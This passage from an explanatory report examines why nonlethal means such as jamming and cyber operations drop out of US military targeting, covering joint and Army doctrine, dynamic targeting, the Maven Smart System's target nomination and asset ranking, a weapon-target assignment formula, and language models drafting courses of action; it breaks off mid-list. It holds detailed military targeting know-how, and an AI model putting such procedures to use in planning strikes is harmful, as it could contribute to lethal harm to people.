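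Timing made the separation worse. Staffs planned some activities weekly and others every two weeks or every month, and a cyber operation or messaging campaign could take months to prepare and take effect. Many of these means also needed permission from higher up. The paper's checklist tells senior leaders to "fight for delegation" of authority over non-kinetic actions, which suggests they seldom received it without asking.

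Northern Command, the US headquarters for North America, dealt with the delay by having a non-kinetic effects group examine new targets while ordinary target development continued. The command could then find out early whether, for example, a cyber operation was possible. Preparing the operation still takes as long, but it starts sooner.

Weaponeers also lacked data on non-kinetic means, and Salas reports that the targeting databases had no proper place for such data. She proposed a manual of cyber or non-kinetic effects to match the one for munitions, but the services first had to decide which attributes it should record. The new manual would probably be much less reliable than the munitions one, because a bomb's effect on a building is fairly predictable, while the effect of jamming or a network attack depends more on how the enemy's system works and what its operators do next.

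Secrecy kept some information from the people who needed it. Some databases were separate and classified at different levels, so a targeting board's folders could leave out options known elsewhere. A senior officer quoted by the trainers said that strikes, information operations and cyber had long been "separated and compartmented". Some of this loss was deliberate, because classification protects capabilities that an enemy could defeat if it learned of them, but planners could not propose means they did not know existed.

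Assessment was the last obstacle, because nonlethal effects are often hard to observe. If a staff cannot tell whether a message or a jamming mission worked, it learns little that would improve its next estimate. Commanders then have less reason to trust such options, and staffs use them less, which produces even less data. Salas calls this a "confidence gap" among commanders and recommends formal evaluation programmes for cyber and electronic warfare.

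Exercises did little to close the gap. At Red Flag, a large air exercise in Nevada, aircrews flew on one range while space and information specialists worked on others. The organisers passed the results between ranges as scripted announcements. Participants therefore learned to expect effects on cue and did not see how long real effects take or how they can fail. Initial training also taught kinetic and non-kinetic capabilities separately.

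### Other definitions of who counts

Some officers thought the joint cycle was the wrong framework for many nonlethal actions. West and Duffy, two doctrine writers at a Marine Corps training organisation, make this case in *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, published by the Field Artillery's professional association. They argue that staffs cannot fit work with allies, civilians and other neutral parties into a cycle built around threats.

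The wording of joint doctrine gives them some support, more than it used to. In 2002 and 2007, a target could be a "behavior" identified for possible action in support of the commander's objectives, and the definition did not require the behaviour to be the enemy's. The 2013 edition narrowed the term to an entity considered for action to alter or neutralise the function "it performs for the adversary", and the 2018 edition kept the link to the adversary. A neutral mayor whose help the commander wants is therefore not a target, although meeting local leaders is one of doctrine's standard examples of a nonlethal capability.

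West and Duffy would keep the six phases but apply them to "entities", whether threatening, neutral or friendly. Staffs would keep a separate list for each group, then combine the approved nominations into one ranked list with a single cut line. They could use lethal effects only against threats. They would also analyse in more depth how each group is likely to react. In West and Duffy's example, an enemy's mechanised troops might surrender under enough force, while its special operations troops might disappear into the population and fight on as insurgents.

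A single list would make the commander weigh a meeting with a mayor directly against a strike on a battery, and both would draw on the same limited staff time. But the proposal does not explain how to rank them. It would also put friendly people on the same list as enemies whom the force may kill, so a clerical error could do much more harm than it would on separate lists. The proposal describes what would follow "if adopted" and reports no trial.

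The Marine Corps has also used the term "relevant actors" for people and groups whose behaviour could affect an operation, whichever side they are on. This avoids calling a friendly official a target. NATO kept the word "target" but defined it more broadly than the United States does, to include people's thinking and behaviour as well as physical things. The United States recorded a reservation to that definition.

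The reservation matters mostly to Americans who serve in NATO headquarters. Under the prefaces of the 2002, 2007 and 2013 editions, commanders in an alliance should follow the allied doctrine that the United States has ratified, and should evaluate the rest and follow it where it applies and is consistent with US law, regulations and doctrine. The same meeting with a village elder might therefore go through the targeting process in one headquarters and through a civil affairs office in another.

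### Did any of this change what staffs did?

There is little sign that changes in doctrine's wording alone led staffs to combine lethal and nonlethal means better. The four editions of the targeting publication gave nonlethal means more and more space, yet Salas in 2017 and the Joint Staff's trainers in 2018 still described the same basic failure. They may have been judging staffs against a standard that rose as capabilities grew, cyber in particular, so practice could have improved and still lagged. No published comparison seems to show that staffs who used the broader definitions chose nonlethal means more often.

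The evidence for organisational changes is better, though still anecdotal. During the Iraq war the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps placed electronic warfare officers in the fires cell of the main ground headquarters. These officers helped shape operations early and taught other units how to ask for jamming. A US-led task force in Afghanistan had similar officers. Salas calls both arrangements successes, but in 2017 she recommended that the services adopt such posts more widely, so the practice had apparently not become standard.

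Nobody appears to have published the share of target files that contained a workable nonlethal option when they reached the commander's board. Without that figure, there is no baseline for later claims that software has increased or reduced the number of nonlethal options. Headquarters might still be able to reconstruct one from old target folders, but many of the nonlethal entries would be classified.

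## What happens to these steps when a target must be engaged within minutes?

When a target may disappear within minutes, staffs still have to identify it, check that engaging it is lawful and choose how to do so, but they work faster, in less detail, and on several tasks at once. Choices made beforehand therefore matter more, including the choice between lethal and nonlethal means. Nonlethal options often came late even when staffs had days to plan. A staff that first considers a nonlethal option after spotting a target will rarely have time to prepare it.

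Staffs handle such targets through dynamic targeting, in which they plan only hours ahead, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025). They also use it to finish work on "on-call" targets, for which they plan an action in advance and then wait for someone to find the target.

### The six steps

Dynamic targeting takes place within phase 5 of the joint targeting cycle. It has six steps of its own, which officers often call the kill chain:

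1. **Find.** Sensors detect something that might be a target. Staffs decide whether to pursue it now, pass it to deliberate targeting, keep examining it or drop it.
2. **Fix.** Staffs point more sensors at it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. They also estimate how long they will have to act.
3. **Track.** Sensors follow the target. If they lose it, staffs may have to go back and find it again.
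4. **Target.** Staffs validate the target, choose a means and obtain approval to use it.
5. **Engage.** The order goes to the chosen unit, which acts against the target.
6. **Assess.** Staffs make a first check of the result and may recommend another attack.

Staffs choose the means in the "target" step, using a shorter version of the capabilities analysis they otherwise do in phase 3. According to the U.S. Air Force, this step can be the longest of the six because it has so many requirements. Staffs can save time by starting it while other steps are under way. The choice also depends on factors such as the weather, the enemy's defences, and which aircraft are close enough and have enough fuel.

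An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to complete all six steps alone, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect much less coordination and a shorter approval process in such cases. When the crew of an armed drone finds a target, it already has a missile on board, so the missile is the obvious choice.

The Air Force says that the kill chain applies equally to nonlethal effects, and gives information and space operations as examples. The last step fits them less well, because a drone crew can usually see at once whether a missile hit, while a nonlethal effect may take months to appear.

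### What doctrine keeps and what it relaxes

The 2018 edition of the joint targeting publication applies the same general standards of diligence and rigour to the intelligence on every target, however quickly it must be engaged. But staffs may describe a dynamic target in less detail before they engage it, and they should consider it fully developed once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. The amount they need depends on the case, so a missile launcher alone in a desert might need only a short description, while the same launcher beside a market would need a much fuller one.

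When time is short, staffs must still confirm the target's identity, validate the target, estimate collateral damage and consult the no-strike list. If they planned the action earlier, they should also check that the target still matters to the commander's objectives.

Time pressure weakens the analysis of means more. The Air Force warns that planners may give less thought to fuze settings and the direction of attack, and that a diverted aircraft may carry munitions poorly suited to the job. These shortcuts can increase the risk of failure, collateral damage and harm to friendly troops. Aircrews may also fly with less protection, because there is less time to arrange jamming and other support.

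The value of leaving a target alone also gets less attention. The restrictions that the Joint Chiefs of Staff list for the "target" step do not include the loss of intelligence that an attack would cause. Staffs can record this concern beforehand on the restricted target list, which contains valid targets with conditions attached, but an unexpected target will not be on it.

*Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC* (Rodriguez, 2024) cites a 2024 edition of the joint publication, so the Joint Staff has apparently replaced the 2018 text, and the wording may have changed. The division into deliberate and dynamic targeting seems to have survived, because the Marine Corps described it in almost the same words in April 2025. The detailed procedures are harder to check because they are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic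 Targeting* (2022), a four-service manual with restricted distribution.

### Time-sensitive targets

A time-sensitive target is one that the joint force commander has validated as needing an immediate response because it threatens friendly forces, or soon will, or because it offers a valuable opportunity that will not last. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the examples of a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction that has just appeared near the force and a wanted enemy leader whose location has just become known. Only the commander can put a target in this category. There should be very few, because each one can take intelligence and strike forces away from planned missions.

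When commanders designate a time-sensitive target, normally before anyone has found it, they accept more risk than usual. They weigh the danger to civilians and friendly forces, and the disruption to other missions, against the danger of letting the target escape. In a major war, a commander might accept a higher risk to civilians to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly. In a limited operation, the same risk might call for slower and more detailed coordination. Commanders should make their risk tolerance clear enough that an officer on the scene can act without asking.

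The commander can decide in advance that a class of targets is worth more risk than usual, but the legal limit on expected harm to civilians still applies to each attack. Nobody can estimate that harm until they know where the target is. A time-sensitive target may also be a "sensitive" one, which needs approval from Washington. A missile site close to many homes could be both, and the commander would then have to get that approval before the chance to strike passes.

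The label "time-sensitive" can also create urgency where there is none. The Air Force notes that staffs use it for some high-priority targets that are not fleeting, such as an enemy headquarters, and that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike. A staff that rushes to attack a headquarters that is not about to move gives up the time it would need to prepare a cyber operation.

### The Army's method and its two tables

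The Army has a four-part targeting method: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Staffs first decide which targets matter and what to do about each of them. Units then use sensors to look for those targets and act against them, and staffs assess the results. Staffs therefore make most of the choice of means at the start, whereas in the joint kill chain they choose the means after someone has found and tracked the target.

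They record their decisions mainly in two tables. The first is the high-payoff target list. Staffs start with high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs to succeed. They then pick the ones whose loss would contribute significantly to the success of the friendly course of action, and rank these as high-payoff targets. Because the list depends on the course of action, staffs should revise it if the commander adopts a different one.

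The second table, the attack guidance matrix, sets out when to engage each type of target, by what means and for what effect. Separate target selection standards specify how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone acts on it. Staffs treat weaker reports as leads to follow up. The commander approves all these products, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023).

The following matrix is an invented example for the river crossing described earlier. Its rows follow the order of the high-payoff target list.

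| Target | When | Effect | Means | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rocket launchers | As soon as found | Destroy | Rocket artillery | Check the area for civilians |
| 2. Air-defence radars | When friendly aircraft are 30 minutes away | Prevent tracking for one hour | Jamming aircraft on call | Request a missile strike if jamming fails |
| 3. Mobile command posts | As soon as found | Destroy | Armed drone | Report the result to the intelligence staff |

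Suppose a drone crew finds a vehicle covered in antennas, and analysts confirm that it is a mobile command post. The duty officer looks at the third row of the table, which lists an armed drone as the means and destruction as the effect. The officer still has to check the surroundings and the rules of engagement, but the staff chose the effect and the means before anyone saw the vehicle. As with the communications relay, jamming the vehicle's radios or listening to them might have helped the crossing more, but the table includes neither option.

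Staffs used such tables long before they had software to read them. The U.S. Army's earlier manual, *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for The Targeting Process*, already calls the four-part method "time-tested". The Joint Targeting School's 2017 student guide, on the Joint Chiefs of Staff website, has sections on the high-payoff target list, attack guidance and a decision matrix for time-sensitive targets. Software can do the lookup much faster, but an officer with a printed sheet could already do it in seconds, because most of the thinking went into writing the table.

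### What this means for nonlethal options

In fast targeting, a nonlethal means is therefore likely to remain an option only if someone wrote it into the table beforehand and arranged for it to be ready. This is an inference from the procedures, because nobody seems to have published figures on how often staffs choose nonlethal means against fleeting targets. There will be exceptions, since the duty officer is free to propose jamming the command post and might do so if a jamming aircraft happened to be overhead.

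A controller can divert a bomber that is already in the air, but most nonlethal means take more arranging. The Air Force notes that most cyber forces work from a separate tasking order. Commands such as Cyber Command may also keep control of their own forces. The Air Force's solution is to have planners prepare on-call electromagnetic, space and cyber missions before the day's operations begin, as they do with strike aircraft on alert.

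Whether these options get into the table depends partly on who helps write it. In the Army, the officer responsible for cyber and electromagnetic warfare helps develop the attack guidance matrix and can nominate related high-payoff targets. The space operations officer also contributes to the matrix. The information operations officer has a say in the targeting guidance and the choice of potential targets. These officers can suggest a nonlethal entry for any row, but the commander must approve it and could approve a matrix made up entirely of strikes.

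### The case for deciding in advance

The best argument for preset choices is speed. Rodriguez, an Army warrant officer, argues that some leaders wrongly treat targeting as something to do only when a target appears. Staffs then have to coordinate aircraft, artillery and airspace at the last moment, and he says they lose important targets because their information is out of date by the time they finish. He wants planners to match each high-payoff target with a particular sensor and firing unit in advance, and to enter the match in the Army's operations software instead of leaving it on briefing slides. His paper, written for an Army course, has no figures on how many targets staffs lose this way, but his explanation is plausible.

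Preset choices also make decisions more consistent, because every shift follows priorities that the commander has approved. Without a table, the night shift might bomb a radar that the day shift would have jammed, perhaps because different specialists were on duty.

Lawyers can also review the choices without time pressure. In the Army they take part in the regular targeting meetings, where they can object to a type of target or a means of engaging it before any crew has to act. A check is still needed at the time of the attack, because a lawyer who confirms in advance that enemy command posts are lawful targets cannot know who will be near one when it is attacked.

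A well-written matrix prepared in advance is probably better for nonlethal options than improvisation. A staff with three days to write one has time to ask the cyber unit what it could do, unlike a duty officer with ten minutes.

### The case against

The main objection is that the situation may change after the commander approves the table. The command post may have moved into a schoolyard, or the commander may have cancelled the river crossing, so destroying the post may no longer be worth the risk. The Air Force warns of "blind target servicing", in which people absorbed in the daily routine keep attacking targets without thinking about the commander's purpose or what the enemy will do next. A table makes this mistake easier to make because a strike that matches its row looks correct.

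Doctrine's partial answer is to check whether the target still matters and where it is. These checks work only if the duty officer feels free to depart from the matrix. An officer who treats the matrix as a default will stop when the facts no longer fit it, but one who treats it as an order may look only for a legal reason not to strike.

Missing options are harder to notice than changed facts. A drone crew can see that a command post is in a schoolyard, but the video won't show that analysts could have listened to the post's radios instead. With a few minutes left, the crew is unlikely to ask.

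## How does targeting software nominate targets and pair them with weapons?

Targeting software finds possible targets in images and other data, helps staffs enter them on a target list, and ranks the aircraft, launchers and munitions that could strike them. In public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, a user does all this on one screen. If the ranked list contains only ways to strike, a hurried user is unlikely to think of a nonlethal option. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published the ranking rule, but under a standard textbook method, jamming could rank last even when it would suit the commander better.

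### What the older tools left to people

Staffs used targeting software long before Maven. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), the older programs estimated the probability of destroying a target, the likely civilian harm and the blast effects, while people generated and validated the targets. The weaponeering models described earlier are programs of this kind, and weaponeers still had to judge whether the models' results made sense.

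Other programs handled the orders. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the Air Force has for decades used the Theater Battle Management Core System to build its air tasking order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period. The program generates the order from a plan that people have already made. The Army and Marine Corps control artillery with another program, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System.

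Staffs did much of the remaining work in Excel and PowerPoint, including most of the coordination behind the joint list of prioritised targets. Headquarters often kept separate copies, which were hard to synchronise. If new information moved a building to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy could still send an aircraft to bomb it.

Planners also matched aircraft to targets themselves. Each strike might need a tanker, an escort and a jamming aircraft, so adding one target late could disrupt many other missions. Planning normally took 72 hours, and the target list closed 36 hours before the flying day began. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that one of them saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly frustrated by the delay.

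Target databases held information that people had collected, which could be badly out of date. *Kill Chain*, an essay on Maven and its forerunners, describes the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav supply directorate but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from three old maps. The aircraft hit the embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's facilities database had not been updated. Each reviewer relied on the previous review, so the target folder looked thoroughly checked.

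Staffs used to spend most of their time collecting information. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that they had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. He had an interest in making the old process look slow, and the figures are probably a rough impression, but they fit the other accounts.

### One target through the Maven Smart System

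The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for people and vehicles. Google worked on it until 2018, when its employees protested, and Palantir then took over. From 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested and refined the platform in exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* has an unofficial transcript. Both sources describe the system as demonstrated, and headquarters may use it differently in war.

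Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search satellite pictures and drone video. When a model finds something that looks like a military vehicle, the software draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

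The models make mistakes, especially in conditions unlike their training data. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed one algorithm getting worse when the weather changed. The developers then worked with them to improve it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a model can also report a wrong label with high confidence, so the confidence score beside a yellow box is an uncertain guide to whether the label is right.

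In human validation, an analyst reviews the label and accepts or rejects it, a step CSIS calls quick and straightforward. "Validation" means something narrower here than in joint doctrine, where it means checking a target against the law of war and the commander's guidance. An analyst who confirms that the yellow box contains a rocket launcher has not yet established that anyone should attack it.

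The user then nominates the detection as a target by moving it into the targeting workflow, which takes three clicks in Stanley's demonstration. It becomes an entry on a target board, a screen with one column for each decision, and moves from left to right as people make those decisions. The public descriptions do not specify how much evidence an entry needs before it can move on. A headquarters could presumably require a full target folder at one of the columns, or very little evidence.

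Staffs take targets from existing intelligence records as well as from yellow boxes. Software can process these records faster, but it doesn't make them more accurate. According to *Kill Chain*, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 was based on a record at least a decade old.

**Ranked strike assets.** Next, a tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender suggests which platforms and munitions to use against the target, and the user compares them. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel requirements among the criteria in the Pentagon's demonstrations. *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on the military news site Sandboxx, lists the most suitable munition, flying time, the weapons on board and the position of friendly forces.

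A summary accompanying the Flecto transcript describes the criteria as configurable, but it appears to be machine-generated, so this needs confirmation. If it is right, someone at each headquarters can change what the ranking favours, and two headquarters could get different lists for the same target.

Most of these criteria measure how easily an asset can reach the target. Munition suitability comes closest to measuring an effect. The published lists do not include the risk to civilians or the intelligence lost by striking, although staffs may consider both elsewhere in the system.

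Stanley calls this stage "COA generation", short for course-of-action generation, and says the software identifies the best asset for the target. In joint doctrine, a course of action is a broad plan, so an officer choosing among three aircraft has three courses of action in Stanley's sense but may have only one in the doctrinal sense.

**Order.** After the user chooses an asset and a person with authority approves the strike, the system sends the order. Army versions can pass target information and fire orders directly to the artillery's control program. Sandboxx reports that the first such order went to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test, and that by 2023 this link was generating fire missions in real operations in the Middle East.

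To assess an attack, the user watches the result through drones and other sensors, and the system can store the damage report. The Flecto summary describes a demonstration that ends with a target more than 95 percent destroyed and no collateral damage. This kind of record works better for a destroyed vehicle than for a jammed radio, which looks the same on video as a working one.

### How much of this could run without people?

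Palantir representatives discussed further automation with Janes, a defence publisher, in May 2026. A person could approve a target and the software could then make the whole connection from sensor to weapon, according to Rozouvan in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on.

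In another example, the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, told Janes that a human remains in the loop. She also said the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal limits.

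These statements describe what the software can do, not which functions US forces have switched on. But they suggest that the easiest decision to automate is the choice of means, which the software makes after one person approves the target and before another releases the missile. Capabilities analysis deals with the same choice. If this choice became automatic, the software could choose a nonlethal means only if it were already on its list, much as a nonlethal means has to be in the Army's attack guidance matrix.

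### How fast is it, and compared with what?

In the best-known comparison, Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven and a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one exercise.

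This comparison is a reasonable basis for believing that the system saves a great deal of labour, but it was not controlled. The corps was working in exercises, while the 2003 cell worked in a war. The published account does not explain how the researchers measured "performance". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later repeated the comparison, as did many news reports, without adding new evidence.

The number of targets also does not measure whether the strikes were right. *Kill Chain* reports that Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting during the 2003 invasion, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs were accurate, but none killed its intended target, because the intelligence was wrong.

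In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. By August 2024 it took less than one minute, a general from the corps said, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. These figures seem to measure how long data takes to travel through the system, which is only part of the time a staff needs to decide.

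The claim of 1,000 recommendations an hour has changed as people have repeated it. In 2024 Probasco wrote that Army leaders "hope" to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. In May 2025 Breaking Defense reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, still described this as a vision the Army was trying to meet. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware, relying on another outlet, reported that he said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Sandboxx wrote that the software nominates up to 1,000 targets an hour.

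A decision, a recommendation and a nomination are different things. Software may well be able to produce 1,000 recommendations in an hour, since that mostly takes computing power, but it is less clear that people can judge that many. One person reviewing them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work evenly would have 72 seconds per target, or 36 seconds if two people had to look at every one. Neither is enough time to call a cyber unit and ask what it could do.

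Actual strikes have been much slower than this. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 14 an hour, with Maven's help. Staffs presumably considered more targets than they struck, but when Breaking Defense asked what the software had contributed, the Pentagon gave no specific examples (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026).

A faster system could in principle leave more time for alternatives. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that ammunition resupply planners could use the hours saved to respond faster or explore other options, but they also list pressure to cut people and time further as a risk of such tools. Whether the saved time goes to alternatives or is cut depends mostly on what commanders ask for.

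Maven Smart System had about 50,000 Pentagon users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to a senior official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Some of them do no targeting, because staffs also use the platform for other work such as logistics. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes a planned eight-hour practical course for operators. Someone can probably learn the screens in eight hours, but not what jamming or a cyber operation could do to a particular target, so a new operator may depend heavily on the options the software lists.

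### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers have studied how to match weapons to targets since the 1950s. The textbook version is called the weapon-target assignment problem. It asks for the assignment that leaves the enemy with the least expected value:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wⱼ for every weapon type j

Here Vᵢ is the numerical value of target i, representing its importance to the enemy. The term pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type j destroys target i, and xᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons assigned to it, which must be zero or a positive whole number. Wⱼ is the number of type j weapons available. Σ means adding all the items, and Π means multiplying them.

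If a missile has a 0.6 chance of destroying a target, the target has a 0.4 chance of surviving. After two missiles, its chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, if the shots are independent. Multiplying the chance of survival by the target's value gives the value the planner expects to remain.

Suppose there are two such missiles and two targets, a command post worth 10 and a radar worth 5. One missile at each leaves 10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.4 = 6. Both missiles at the command post leave 10 × 0.16 + 5 = 6.6, so splitting them is better. If the radar were worth only 3, splitting them would leave 5.2 and doubling up would leave 4.6, so both missiles should go to the command post. With hundreds of targets and weapons, the number of possible assignments is enormous, so software usually looks for a good assignment instead of the best one.

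The formula is useful when the commander wants to destroy as much as possible with limited weapons. But it has no term for civilian harm, for the intelligence a target provides, or for how long an effect lasts. Adding a weapon with any chance of success always lowers the total, so the best assignment never holds back a weapon that could do some damage. More elaborate versions keep weapons for later targets or subtract a penalty for harm, but designers have to choose to add these features.

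No public source shows that Maven uses this formula. CSIS reports that an algorithm can propose and rank assets for a strike, but does not say what rule it uses. In the demonstrations, the software ranks assets for one target at a time, which a simple weighted score could do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using software like that of parcel companies to allocate aircraft across a whole air campaign. They also think AI tools are unlikely to do weaponeering reliably, so experienced people would still have to match munitions to targets.

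### How jamming can come last

The earlier example of the communications relay shows how much depends on the score. Suppose the commander now needs the relay silent for only six hours, while the first units cross the river, and the staff has a bomber and a jamming aircraft available. The numbers here are invented.

The relay has a value of 10, and the bomb has a 0.9 probability of destroying it. Under the textbook formula, the strike leaves a value of 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1. Jamming does no physical damage, so its damage probability is 0 and it leaves a value of 10. It therefore ranks last, tied with doing nothing, even though it might do exactly what the commander asked.

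The staff could instead let p stand for the probability of six hours' silence. If p is 0.9 for the strike and 0.8 for jamming, the strike leaves 1 and jamming leaves 2. Jamming is now a serious option, but it still ranks below the strike because the formula does not count the harm to the town.

A third way is to subtract a penalty for expected harm from the probability of six hours' silence. The penalty might be 0.3 for the strike, because of the homes nearby, and 0.05 for jamming, because some emergency calls may fail. The strike would then score 0.6 and jamming 0.75.

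| What the score measures | Strike | Jamming | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value left after physical damage (lower is better) | 1 | 10 | Strike |
| Value left after six hours' silence (lower is better) | 1 | 2 | Strike |
| Chance of six hours' silence minus a harm penalty (higher is better) | 0.6 | 0.75 | Jamming |

The third score measures what the commander asked for, but it is not neutral either. If the staff set the strike's penalty below 0.15, the strike would again score highest. The penalty determines how much danger to civilians counts against the strike, so a commander should know who chose it. If the relay had to stay silent for two months, the jammer's probability would fall close to zero and the strike would score much higher than the jammer.

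### Four reasons a nonlethal means can drop out

A missing jammer looks the same on the screen whatever the reason, but different reasons need different remedies, and more than one can apply at once.

Software can rank only the assets that someone has entered or connected. The unit that owns the jammer might not report its position to the system, or planners might have entered the jammer only as support for another strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe electronic warfare in the air tasking process as a service that supporting aircraft provide to strike aircraft, along with escort and rescue. Software built on that arrangement would offer the jammer as protection for the bomber and would not compare the two as alternatives. Listening to the relay is even less likely to appear as an option, because it is not an asset with a location and a fuel state.

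The jammer may be on the list without a probability. The software might treat the blank as zero and rank the jammer last, remove the row, or show the row marked "unknown". Only in the last case would the user know to ask about the missing data. Salas described this gap in the targeting databases in 2017. Filling the blank with a guess would get the jammer into the ranking, but the commander might then trust a number based on little evidence.

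**The objective does not reward nonlethal options.** Good data will not help a nonlethal option if the score measures physical damage, as in the first row of the table. Ranking by time to strike can have the same result. A cyber operation that needs a week of approvals will rank below a drone that is four minutes away, even if the commander could easily wait a week. This problem is the hardest to notice because every number on the screen may be correct.

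**The option is on another network.** Cyber units may keep their options on a separate classified system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that classification, compartmentation (which restricts secrets to named people) and communications limits often forced staffs to revise separate copies of their targeting documents. Maven can restrict data by role or clearance, as Probasco notes, so two officers could see different options for the same target. This can help people with different clearances use one platform, but a user without the right clearance may not know that an option is missing. Unlike the other three causes, this one is partly deliberate, because secrecy protects the capability.

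### Do jamming and cyber options appear in Maven?

The public evidence does not settle whether the software also ranks nonlethal options. CSIS, Sandboxx and the Flecto transcript all describe the ranking in terms of strikes. But demonstrations for a general audience would probably leave out sensitive capabilities, particularly cyber ones, so the classified versions may well have options that nobody has shown in public.

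Some evidence suggests that people who work with nonlethal means use the platform or have supported it. Probasco reports that the February 2023 exercise brought US Space Force operations into the system, and she lists the Air Force's cyber organisation among the project's supporters. Neither fact shows that a nonlethal option appeared beside a target. The Space Force may have contributed satellite data for strikes, and the cyber organisation's support may have concerned data or networks.

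Sandboxx reports that in December 2025 the Army's headquarters for southern Europe and Africa connected Maven to Dataminr, a service that sends alerts about breaking news. The headquarters aimed to support information operations and help staff follow opinion on social media. The connection gives staff a better picture of what people are hearing, which they could use to plan a message, but the article does not mention the system proposing a message instead of a strike.

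Adding nonlethal options such as jamming looks technically possible. In March 2026, Palantir published examples of outside programs feeding their results into Maven, so a program that plans jamming could perhaps do the same. It would still need usable data and a score that credits silencing a target as well as destroying it. A published screenshot of the recommender with a jammer in its ranked list would be much better evidence than these examples.

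## Can software write courses of action that differ from one another?

Software can write courses of action in seconds, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much they differ. The public tests measure how many options the software produces, how quickly it produces them and whether each one would work. Doctrine also calls for each course of action to differ significantly from the others, so ten workable ways to bomb the same building would not meet the standard. Claims about the software are also hard to compare because officials use "course of action" in two senses.

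### Two meanings of "course of action"

Cameron Stanley used "courses of action" in the narrower sense in his March 2026 demonstration of Maven, to mean different ways to strike a target that the user had already picked. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the same talk and adds that these courses of action cover the direction of attack and the munitions. In the doctrinal sense, some courses of action might leave that target alone.

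Stanley's usage is reasonable in ordinary English, but someone who hears that Maven "generates courses of action" could mistakenly assume that it drafts broad plans for a whole mission. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats creating and testing courses of action as one task for AI tools and matching assets and fires as another.

Maven may do both. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that the system can search large collections of intelligence reports and draft "potential future courses of action". CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. These descriptions sound closer to planning, but neither includes an example.

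The Pentagon's newer Agent Network has the same ambiguity. The Pentagon launched this set of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will recommend courses of action, and the first uses include predictive targeting. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) calls the output "structured decision options", but the headline of Tucker (2026) is *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. If that headline is right, much of the output will be courses of action in Stanley's sense.

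### How a language model writes a plan

A language model writes a plan from whatever text and images its users supply. The clearest published example is an experimental Army system, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe together with its full prompt. The two Army Research Laboratory scientists used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now an old model. Their system worked in six steps:

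1. **Role.** The researchers instructed the model to act as a commander's assistant and to give every friendly unit one order.
2. **Doctrine.** They supplied a few sentences of Army doctrine that listed forms of manoeuvre, such as the flank attack and infiltration, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks.
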